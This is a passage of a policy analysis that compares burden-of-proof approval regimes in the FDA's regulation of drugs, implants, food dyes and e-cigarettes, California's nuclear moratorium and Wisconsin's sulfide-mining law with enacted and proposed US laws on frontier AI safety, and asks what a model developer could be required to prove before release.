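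Women with silicone breast implants sued over immune diseases, and Dow Corning, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants caused those diseases, but it found that ruptures, infections and painful hardening were common. The FDA approved silicone implants from two companies, Allergan and Mentor, in November 2006, and limited cosmetic use to women aged 22 or over. The companies' main studies had followed about 1,700 women for three or four years.

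This was a de facto moratorium on most cosmetic use, and it lasted more than fourteen years even though the standard required only "reasonable assurance". The companies knew how to get the missing evidence, unlike a developer asked to prove that a model could never cause a catastrophe. They had to follow patients and count ruptures, and they could have started in the 1960s. But measuring a ten-year rupture rate takes ten years, and the FDA eventually approved the implants without that figure, on condition that each company follow about 40,000 women for a decade.

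That condition worked badly. By 2011 Mentor had three-year data for only about a fifth of the women in its study. Researchers also linked textured implants to a rare lymphoma that usually appears years after surgery, and Allergan withdrew its textured implants in 2019 at the FDA's request. The studies before approval had been too small and short to have much chance of detecting the lymphoma.

### What an FDA for AI would lack

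Drug companies could meet the 1962 standard because the kind of experiment it required already existed. British researchers had published a well-known randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, and nobody in *Hynson* disputed that the FDA's rules expressed well-established scientific principles. Many tests exist for frontier AI, but there is no comparable agreement about which would show that a model is safe.

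A drug also has a defined use. Lutrexin had to work for the conditions its maker, Hynson, named, and Hynson could have dropped one of them and kept the rest. The FDA's rules required companies to standardise the drug they tested so that the results would apply to the drug they sold. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses, and other people can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools after testing.

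A drug trial looks for a difference between two groups in something doctors can measure, such as survival, whereas a trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen would have to support the claim that there is no difference. Suppose 200 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, and half of them are allowed to use the model. If both groups fail, the model may be useless to an attacker, or the task may have been too hard for anyone to finish in the time allowed.

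The FDA faces this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The agency explains in its June draft that such a result could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did, so it relies on earlier trials in which the old drug had a large and consistent effect. An AI tester could do something similar by giving a third group of novices an expert tutor. If the tutored group succeeds and the group with the model doesn't, the trial can evidently detect useful help, and the model didn't provide it. This would be good evidence, but only about one danger from one version of the model.

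Carpenter and Ezell identify related obstacles to approval regulation, including deep uncertainty about harms, the difficulty of defining the regulated product, and the possibility that the risks are transmissible. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient who hoped to benefit, so it makes sense to weigh the harms against the benefits. But a pandemic started with a model's help would kill people who had never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell don't dismiss approval altogether, and they expect that better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the obstacles.

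Advocates and critics of an FDA for AI often have different products in mind. Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage collected in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, propose a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. Thierer and Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, oppose requiring approval for new AI applications, which could include thousands of small products. Objections to the paperwork are much stronger against the broader scheme.

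Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* appeals to the history of snake oil. Clark Stanley sold a liniment under that name until federal chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and he was fined $20. But his offence was mislabelling, so his case supports a duty to describe AI products truthfully. American drug makers had that duty for 32 years before any of them had to apply to the FDA.

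The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) has a better answer to the lack of evidence. Drug companies produce evidence because they can't enter the market without it, whereas rich technology firms can treat fines as a budget item. On this view, the evidence about AI is poor partly because no company's sales depend on it. The review of old drugs fits that account well, since most of the claims that companies had made without having to prove them turned out to lack support. But the FDA's veto gave companies a reason to run controlled trials, which scientists already knew how to run. Some of the tests an AI regulator would need haven't been invented, so if it required evidence now, it would have to refuse models or accept something less until they were.

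The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that President Trump's June order might have created an FDA for AI in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks because of export controls, and returned with guardrails that limited what it could do. OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato complained that nobody knew what had made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The FDA's process is clearer on that point. The agency publishes its criteria, and its June draft advises companies that plan to rely on one trial to discuss this with the agency before the trial begins.

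## Laws that forbid an activity until safety is demonstrated

The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have some discretion over how much evidence is enough. Legislatures sometimes remove that discretion, as Congress did for food additives that cause cancer, California did for new nuclear reactors, and Wisconsin did for mines in sulfide ore. In all three cases, the outcome depended mostly on the wording of the law. Such laws are unusual. When a legislature requires only "safe" conditions, American courts tend to assume that it will tolerate some risk.

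### What "safe" means by default

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. Oil companies challenged the new limit.

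The Supreme Court struck it down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people take risks whenever they drive a car or breathe city air. OSHA therefore had to show first that the old limit more likely than not left workers with a significant risk. He gave a rough idea of the scale. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well think that one in a thousand is. (Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason, that Congress had left too much of the decision to the agency.)

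Justice Marshall, who had written the laetrile decision a year earlier, dissented. He objected that workers would now bear the danger whenever science couldn't measure it. OSHA then did the calculation, estimated about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers who spent their careers at the old limit, and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. The burden of proof didn't change the final rule, but it kept the weaker limit in force for most of the nine years between the two adoptions.

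### Additives that no evidence could save

Food law puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't use a new additive until the FDA has found the use safe. The rule has the form of a demonstrated safety law, but it works much like drug approval. The FDA takes "safe" to mean a reasonable certainty of no harm, and companies have met that test for thousands of uses. Toxicologists typically find the largest dose that does animals no harm, divide it by a safety factor, often 100, and check that people will consume less than the result.

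The Delaney clause overrides this method for one kind of harm. Under the clause, no additive counts as safe if it induces cancer in people or animals. Congress added it to the law on food additives in 1958 and to the law on colours in 1960. Its author, Representative James Delaney of New York, was reacting to an FDA decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He thought the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked" (quoted in *Les v. Reilly*, 9th Cir. 1992).

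Congress chose such a rigid rule partly because scientists knew little about safe doses. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. His scientists would use their full judgement to decide whether a substance caused cancer, but would have no discretion once they found that it did. If somebody later found a sound way to set safe doses, he said, the government would ask Congress for permission to use it.

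In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, on the ground that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. Estimates put the lifetime cancer risk at most at 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA suggested that any lifetime risk below 1 in a million would qualify as trivial. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit held "with some reluctance" that the Delaney Clause has no exception for trivial risks.

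The court accepted that these risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, every 250 days carries about nine times the risk of Red No. 19, the worse of the two dyes. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used Orange No. 17, there would have been about a 1% chance of even one resulting cancer. The case for banning Red No. 19 was stronger, since the same calculation gives up to 27 cancers. The court also recognized that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer that couldn't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other kind of poisoning.

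A few months earlier, the same court had decided that the Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" allowed acceptable risks, and had cited the Benzene case. It couldn't read the Delaney clause that way, because Congress had given the FDA discretion over every hazard of colour additives except cancer. The judges could see why legislators might have wanted this, since cancer frightened the public and colours seemed to have little value. One representative had said she liked bright lipstick but would do without any shade that nobody could make safely.

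The clause also came to cover many more substances as science improved, although Congress had not changed its wording. The cosmetics industry told the court that four human carcinogens were known in 1958, and that by 1978 there were 37, along with more than 500 substances known to cause cancer in animals.

For pesticides, a residue on raw food was subject to a flexible limit, but the Delaney clause applied if processing concentrated the residue above that limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to keep allowing four pesticides, including benomyl on raisins and tomato products, because their risk was negligible, which in EPA practice generally meant 1 in a million or lower, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1992 that the degree of risk didn't matter, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides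 might have to be withdrawn, and the agency's former head warned that more harmful ones could replace them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

Congress resolved the problem in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and applied one test, a reasonable certainty of no harm, to residues in both raw and processed food. The act left the clause in force for other additives.

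That is why the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and cakes, in January 2025. Studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats fed a diet containing up to 4% dye. In its order in the Federal Register (2025), the agency explains that the tumours arise through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and are unlikely in people. It puts the dose without relevant effects at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Even a hundredth of that dose, about 0.36 milligrams, is more than the highest consumption it estimated, 0.25 milligrams. (The order gives the margin between the 35.8 and 0.25 figures as 210-fold, but they imply about 143.) The FDA concluded that the dye meets the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but that it had to revoke the approval anyway. FDA (2025), its public notice, adds that the available science doesn't support claims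 that the dye puts people at risk. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and drug companies until 18 January 2028.

The FDA had made the finding about rats in 1990, when it ended the dye's use in cosmetics. It kept the approvals for food and ingested drugs for another 35 years, and revoked them only after consumer and health groups petitioned it to apply the clause. So even a law that gives an agency no discretion can go unapplied until someone asks the agency to apply it.

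### Waiting for Washington to bury its waste

California's 1976 law bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and has federal approval. Either house of the state legislature can then reject the finding. The law exempted certain plants, and both reactors at Diablo Canyon started commercial operation in the mid-1980s.

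A utility can't satisfy this condition by designing a better reactor. Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, and a trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans for nuclear plants if the courts struck down this and other provisions. Planning a plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it filed a notice of intention. Few companies would keep spending money on planning a plant while they waited for a federal decision with no date.

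In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, while the states decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense. The Court rejected California's argument that a state could also forbid new plants until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. The law survived because California said its purpose was economic. Without permanent disposal, the pools that hold spent fuel would fill up, and reactors might have to shut down at a cost nobody could predict. A legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic", and the justices declined to look for a hidden motive.

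Officially, then, California's rule isn't a safety standard, and it would have been void if it were. A state that copied it for AI would have the same problem if Congress gave the federal government sole authority over AI safety.

The NRC faced the same uncertainty about waste in 1977 but kept licensing reactors, because it judged that progress towards disposal, together with temporary storage, was sufficient. California's law requires a technology that has already been demonstrated, so progress alone doesn't satisfy it.

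Almost fifty years later, the condition is still unmet. The federal government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but technical, legal and managerial problems have stalled the programme. Neither the Energy Commission nor the NRC has found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 925* (2026) notes that the United States has no disposal site for high-level waste. Finland has dug a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but the law requires approval by an American agency.

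Assembly Member Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647 in February 2026 to exempt certain reactor designs from the moratorium, which would have effectively ended it, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By May, legislators had replaced the exemption with a required study, leaving the moratorium in place. The bill became law on 30 September, and the Energy Commission must assess the potential of new nuclear plants by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026).

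New Jersey instead replaced its 1973 law, which required a plan for radioactive waste that followed NRC standards on disposal. The governor's office called this requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Under the new law, a state official can approve a plant on the basis of safe storage that complies with NRC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. A utility can build such storage itself.

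### A clean mine somewhere else

Sulfide ore can produce sulfuric acid when miners expose it to air and water, and the acid washes heavy metals into rivers and groundwater. In the 1990s Exxon backed a plan for a large underground zinc and copper mine near Crandon, in northern Wisconsin. The state legislature responded in 1998 with a law that its supporters call "Prove It First". It passed by 29 votes to 3 in the Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

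An applicant had to point to one sulfide mine that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without polluting it. The mines could be anywhere in the United States or Canada, as long as the ore and surrounding rock could generate acid. They didn't have to resemble the proposed mine, and according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, legislators repeatedly rejected amendments that would have required similar geology. An applicant could therefore cite a mine in the Arizona desert to support one in the wet forests of Wisconsin, which made the test less informative than its nickname suggests.

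The company behind the Crandon project offered three examples in January 1999. The McLaughlin gold mine in California had been operating since 1983, the Cullaton Lake gold mine in northern Canada had closed in 1985, and the Sacaton copper mine in Arizona had run from 1972 to 1984. In May 2002 the department told the company that Sacaton did not qualify. The department had no reason to believe that Sacaton had polluted anything, but said there was "simply not enough information" about the years since the mine closed. The other two were still under review when two Native American tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003 and ended the project.

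WPR's *Gov. Walker signs bill lifting mining moratorium* reports that state regulators never issued a final determination under the law. Nobody therefore established that the standard was impossible to meet, and companies mostly didn't try to meet it. According to the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty (2021), critics argued that firms hesitated to pay for exploration when the state couldn't guarantee that any example would qualify.

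Much of the later argument concerned the Flambeau mine, a copper mine near Ladysmith that Wisconsin had licensed before the law existed. State Senator Tom Tiffany said Flambeau proved that a sulfide mine could operate safely, which made the moratorium moot. But the mine had run for only four years, too short to meet the ten-year operating test. At most it could have served as the closed mine in an application, and whether it qualified was disputed because of pollution. The Associated Press' *State lawmaker wants to lift state mining moratorium* (2017) reported that a federal judge found the mine had discharged a minimal amount of copper into state waters, and that an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2013. The appeals court held that the company was entitled to rely on its state mining permit, which didn't settle whether the water was clean.

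Such cases mattered because the Wisconsin Statutes' *Moratorium on issuance of permits for mining of sulfide ore bodies* (2017) defined pollution as degradation that a legal proceeding had determined to be a violation of any environmental law. An agreed fine counted even if the company did not admit liability, so a mine could disqualify itself by paying a small fine to avoid a lawsuit. Flambeau had won its appeal and arguably had no violation on its record, but it would still have needed monitoring data that showed no significant pollution. The Sierra Club maintained that none of the mines the industry had cited, including Flambeau, qualified.

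The legislature repealed the requirement in 2017, by 19 votes to 14 in the Senate and 53 to 38 in the Assembly. Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the original law as an Assembly member, signed the repeal and said that mining technology had improved since 1998. *How Wisconsin can help America make things again* (Tiffany, 2017) had quoted an argument that the state could already judge each proposal on its merits, and that the requirement did not improve anyone's understanding of environmental safety.

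From July 2018, applicants had to defend predictions about their own mine. The department has to find that the proposed technology can comply with the laws on air, water and waste, according to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*. It can also require computer models of how a waste site will behave for up to 250 years after closure, and the operator has to show that money will be available for repairs over the same period, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134* (2017). Nobody can check a 250-year forecast in time to act on it, but a company can produce one and regulators can dispute its assumptions.

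### Why the demonstrations never came

Nobody has met the requirement in any of these cases by demonstrating what the law required. Congress lifted the requirement for pesticide makers and Wisconsin's legislature lifted the one for mining companies, while California is still waiting. A different feature of each law prevented the demonstration.

The Delaney clause allows no cancer risk, however small. Once an additive has caused cancer in an appropriate animal test, further research on doses can't get it approved. An AI law would work the same way if it barred every model that had ever helped a tester with a dangerous task. Developers sometimes test models with the safeguards switched off to find out the most harm they could do, much as toxicologists feed rats enormous doses of dye. Under such a law, a model that helped during this test would be barred no matter how well its safeguards worked,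 so developers would have a strong reason not to run the test.

California made construction depend on an event outside the applicant's control. A frontier developer would be in a similar position if it could release a model only after a federal agency had approved some general method of controlling advanced AI. The developer could contribute research but couldn't grant the approval, and might wait years because of someone else's budget or lawsuit. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely work the same way.

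Wisconsin required a track record before it allowed new mines, so new mines in the state could not add to that record. Mines in the rest of the United States and in Canada could still supply the evidence. A national AI law would be impossible to satisfy if it required several years of harmless public use before companies could release a new kind of AI, and did not count other countries' experience. Drug law avoids this problem by letting companies test unapproved drugs on volunteers.

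A long track record is also evidence about old technology. A mine that had been closed for ten years when Walker signed the repeal had shut by 2007, so its record revealed little about later improvements. AI models change much faster than mines, and a model with ten years of clean operation would be obsolete.

Many supporters of these laws would say the delay was intended. Clean Wisconsin's *Passed Mining Moratorium Act* counts it as a victory that the 1998 law "essentially put an end to" many types of metallic mining. The Sierra Club quoted a geochemist, Robert Moran, who knew of no sulfide mine in the world that had met the law's criteria without degrading water quality in the long term. On this view, the industry's failure to find a clean mine was the best reason to keep the law. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* reports a similar argument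 from opponents of new reactors in California, who say that after fifty years the country is no closer to a responsible solution for spent fuel.

That answer is good when the lack of a demonstration is evidence of danger. If every sulfide mine eventually pollutes, a state has good reason to refuse the next one. The answer is weaker for Sacaton, which failed because nobody had collected enough data, and it doesn't work for Red No. 3, which the FDA considers safe.

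The value of the activity matters too. Many members of Congress thought food colouring and lipstick shades were worth almost nothing, so Congress could accept a rule that some additives would never satisfy. A legislature that imposed an equally rigid rule on frontier AI would give up much more, and would need to believe that the danger was great enough to justify the loss.

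## A flexible standard that refused almost everyone: flavoured e-cigarettes

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company may sell a new tobacco product in the United States if the FDA finds that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This standard has none of the rigid wording that kept out cosmetic dyes and sulfide mines. The company doesn't have to show that the product is safe, which would be practically impossible for tobacco. Instead, the FDA weighs gains and losses across the whole population, including whether current users become more likely to quit and whether other people become more likely to start. An e-cigarette that addicts some people can therefore pass if it gets enough smokers off cigarettes. Yet the FDA refused about a million flavoured products in 2021 and didn't authorise any e-cigarette in a fruit or dessert flavour until May 2026.

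### A million refusals

Under the Act, the company has the burden of proof, and the FDA must refuse an application if the company doesn't make the required showing. The evidence has to come from "well-controlled investigations" or from other "valid scientific evidence" that the agency considers sufficient, so Congress left the FDA to decide how much evidence is enough. Congress also gave the agency 180 days to rule on each application. Altria (2026), the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, said in a complaint filed in September that the FDA has never met that deadline.

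The FDA extended the Act to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale. It moved the deadline for applications several times, once under a court order, and settled on 9 September 2020. By then companies had applied for more than 6 million e-cigarette products, according to HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*, an audit by the health department's inspector general. (That figure exaggerates the variety. The official list of authorised products, FDA (2026), counts one tobacco flavour in three nicotine strengths as three products.)

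At a public meeting in 2018, the FDA told companies preparing applications that "no specific studies are required". In guidance issued in June 2019, it added that it didn't generally expect long-term studies. Companies could cite published research on other products if they explained why it applied to their own. The agency also called marketing plans "critical", because they would show how the companies meant to keep their products away from children.

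Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, which bottle flavoured nicotine liquid, applied on the last day. Triton's application was nine gigabytes. The two companies submitted published trials, customer surveys and plans to sell only through age-restricted shops and websites, but no new study of whether their own flavours helped smokers quit.

On 26 August 2021, almost a year after the deadline, the FDA announced that it had refused about 55,000 flavoured products. It now wanted such products to be supported by a randomised trial, a cohort study (which follows the same people over time) or something comparably robust. It refused 946,000 products in just over two weeks. Triton and Vapetasia asked for time to run the studies, but the FDA rejected their applications in mid-September without acknowledging the request. It wrote that it had not evaluated their marketing plans "for the sake of efficiency".

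The number of applications helps explain the shortcut. In five years, the FDA has acted on applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products of all kinds (Koplow 2026, *CTP Acting Director Statement*). An agency with that workload has a strong reason to check each application for one kind of study and refuse any that lack it.

### Better than what?

The study also had to show that the flavoured product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette did.

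Suppose 10,000 smokers try a mango e-cigarette and 1,500 of them give up cigarettes. If 500 would have quit without any e-cigarette, the product has helped 1,000 people. But if 1,400 would have quit with a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette, the mango flavour has helped only 100. Now suppose the flavour also attracts 300 teenagers, and the agency gives a new teenage user the same weight as a smoker who quits. The benefit then outweighs the harm if the agency compares the mango e-cigarette with no e-cigarette, but not if it compares it with the tobacco-flavoured one. The Act doesn't specify which comparison to make or how much weight to give new teenage users and smokers who quit.

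The FDA's choice was sensible, since smokers could already buy tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes and the extra risk to teenagers came from the flavour. But it made the evidence much harder to produce. A trial needs about 140 smokers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between quit rates of 15% and 5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 19,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 14%.

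### The makers' case and the FDA's

Triton and Vapetasia argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. In January 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed by ten votes to six. In *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Oldham (2024) wrote that the FDA had sent manufacturers on a "wild goose chase". He held that the agency had not given fair notice of the studies it would require, had not admitted to changing its position, and had ignored the companies' good-faith reliance on its earlier advice. He noted that none of the million applications contained those studies, and thought it unlikely that every manufacturer had misread the guidance unreasonably.

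He called the result a "de facto ban" on flavoured e-cigarettes. The Act treats a ban on flavours as a product standard, which the FDA may adopt only after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. In his view, the agency had reached the same result through individual refusals, without following that process.

The FDA's defence began with the well-documented danger to young people. In 2020, 3.6 million children reported using e-cigarettes, including a fifth of high school students. Among the high school users, 85% used flavoured products, up from 65% in 2014. Triton and Vapetasia sold flavours such as pink lemonade and pound cake, under names like "Jimmy The Juice Man Strawberry Astronaut". The agency called the evidence that flavours help adults switch from cigarettes "far from conclusive". Judge Haynes, dissenting from Oldham's opinion, thought this decided the case, because the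 companies had to show a benefit to adults large enough to outweigh the harm to young people and hadn't done so. Most other appeals courts that had considered such refusals sided with the FDA.

The FDA's advice and its later demand conflict less than Oldham suggests. The 2019 guidance defined a long-term study as one lasting six months or more, so a three-month randomised trial could have been consistent with both the advice and the demand. The guidance also warned that laboratory work alone would generally not be enough. The comparison with tobacco flavour was much harder to foresee. The FDA based it on one sentence, in a 52-page document, that recommended comparing a product's health risks with those of others in its category.

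### What the Supreme Court decided

On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Justice Alito stressed that a court may not substitute its judgement for the agency's, according to Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. An agency may change its position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives reasons, and considers serious reliance on the old position. Alito conceded that the FDA seemed to have been "feeling its way toward a final stance" and had not told companies clearly what they must provide. But he found the refusals "sufficiently consistent" with the guidance on three disputed points: the kind of study, the comparison with tobacco flavour, and the treatment of bottled liquids alongside cartridges.

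As the magazine Reason reports, Alito read the guidance to mean that a company could do without a controlled trial, but would then need other rigorous evidence about its own products. He also wrote that a company's belief about which products the FDA would choose to pursue is not a "serious reliance interest", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with the description of the FDA as still working out its position. She thought the agency had reasonably left companies some choice about the form of their evidence and had never suggested that it would relax the statutory test.

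The ruling gives applicants little protection against vague guidance, because the vaguer an agency's guidance is, the more easily a court will find the agency's decision consistent with it.

The Court did not decide whether reading the marketing plans would have changed the FDA's decision. The FDA did not contest the Fifth Circuit's finding that it had changed its position on these plans, but it argued that reading them would have made no difference, because it had later refused other companies with very similar plans. The justices held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test when it rejected this argument, and sent the case back.

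The Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA again on 19 August 2026, in a case brought by other manufacturers. According to LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the court held that the requirement for a comparison with tobacco flavour was in substance a binding rule, which the FDA could not adopt without public notice and comment. Oldham had made a related point in a footnote in 2024. The decision concerns procedure, so the FDA could propose the same requirement, take comments and adopt it. Manufacturers would then know about the requirement before applying, but many might still be unable to meet it.

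### Mango and blueberry

On 5 May 2026 the FDA authorised four products from the company Glas, including a mango pod and a blueberry pod, the first it had authorised in any flavour other than tobacco or menthol. Buyers must verify their age with a government ID and pair the e-cigarette with a phone (FDA, 2026). The device stops working when it is away from the phone, and an app makes random biometric checks on the user.

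In a three-month study by Glas, users of its mango and blueberry e-cigarettes did not differ significantly from smokers given a tobacco-flavoured one (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). The FDA had required this comparison of everyone else in 2021, and menthol products from Juul and NJOY had met the requirement. The FDA explained in a memo that Glas didn't need to show any extra benefit for adults because few young people were likely to get past the age lock. Health groups and some members of Congress condemned the decision.

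The reasoning fits the Act, because if almost no teenagers can use a product, a small benefit to adults is enough to outweigh the harm. Oldham had made the same argument in 2024, using an imaginary product that helps one smoker quit and that no non-smoker can get. But a locked device is much stronger evidence than a promise to check IDs in shops, so the Glas decision doesn't show that Triton should have won in 2021.

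In May 2026 companies could lawfully sell 45 e-cigarette products, according to HealthDay (2026). The official list includes both devices and refills, with a warning that authorisation doesn't mean a product is safe. On 28 August the FDA authorised an updated Juul device with tobacco and menthol cartridges, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026). Juul plans to apply for other flavours.

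The Act was a de facto moratorium for makers of fruit and dessert flavours for more than four and a half years, and the moratorium ended without any change to the Act's wording. In 2021 the FDA would accept only evidence of an added benefit to adults, but in 2026 it also accepted evidence that a device prevented young people from using it. Both policies are compatible with the standard "appropriate for the protection of the public health", so a company could not have learned from the statute in 2020 which study to run.

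An AI law could produce the same result. Suppose a developer may release a frontier model if the release is "appropriate for the protection of public safety", which sounds milder than "proven safe". The agency says in its guidance that no particular test is required, so the developer submits its red-team results and published research on similar models. Eleven months later, the agency announces that it wants a controlled trial comparing the new model's benefits with those of the developer's previous, less dangerous one. The developer has no such trial, and the model may be obsolete by the time it has run one. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the agency publish its evidence rules well before applications are due, and by giving applicants time to run a new study if the rules change, but neither measure would help if nobody knew how to run the study.

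### Refused but still on sale

Despite the refusals, more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the United States in early 2026, when the FDA had authorised 39, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026). *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*, by the anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, reports that nearly all the unauthorised ones are flavoured disposables. It also reports that the amount of nicotine sold rose by 249% between 2020 and 2024, largely because disposable devices became bigger and stronger.

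The ban that manufacturers complained of therefore mainly hurt the companies that obeyed it. A firm that withdrew its products after a refusal lost its customers to firms that ignored the FDA, and teenagers could still buy fruit flavours. In 2026 the FDA began allowing some leeway for products under review but not yet authorised, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours easier approval.

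Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, so frontier AI would be easier to police than disposable vapes until a developer publishes the model's weights.

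## The AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026: who must prove what

Three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. New York's law originally forbade releases that create an "unreasonable risk", but the state replaced that rule about three months after the governor signed it. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though its members have proposed measures ranging from licensed assessors to a ban on superintelligence.

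In the table, a framework is the document in which a company describes how it tests for catastrophic risk and limits it.

| Measure | What must be true | Who must prove it | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer follows its own published framework | The state, if it sues | A court | After a breach |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text | Release creates no "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The state, if it sues | A court | After release, or before it by injunction |
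| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | As in California | As in California | A court | After a breach |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | The state, if it sues | A court, with a yearly report from an auditor | After a breach |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks are acceptable | The developer | The developer first, then EU regulators | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act, assessments | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Not specified | A licensed private assessor | At least every six months |
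| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary, then a court | At any time |
| Senate talks | The developer takes reasonable steps | The developer, on request | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The model poses an imminent threat of mass harm | The government | A judge | Before the harm |
| Sanders and Casar bill | The model isn't superintelligent, and a regulator has review rules | Unsettled | A new federal agency | Before development |

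Hardly any of these measures specify how strong the evidence must be, so the table has no column for it. In a civil suit under the state laws, the attorney general would ordinarily have to show that a violation was more likely than not.

### Holding companies to their own promises

California passed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to write, implement and publish a framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per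 violation.

The law requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework, but it sets no maximum level of risk. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps novices with more than two steps of making a pathogen, while a rival promises only that its safety committee will consider the test results. If both release models that help with five steps, the first company has broken the law, but the rival hasn't as long as its committee considered the results.

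This gives companies a reason to promise less, although a vague framework may embarrass them in front of customers and investors. A strict framework at one company could also count against its rivals in a negligence case.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

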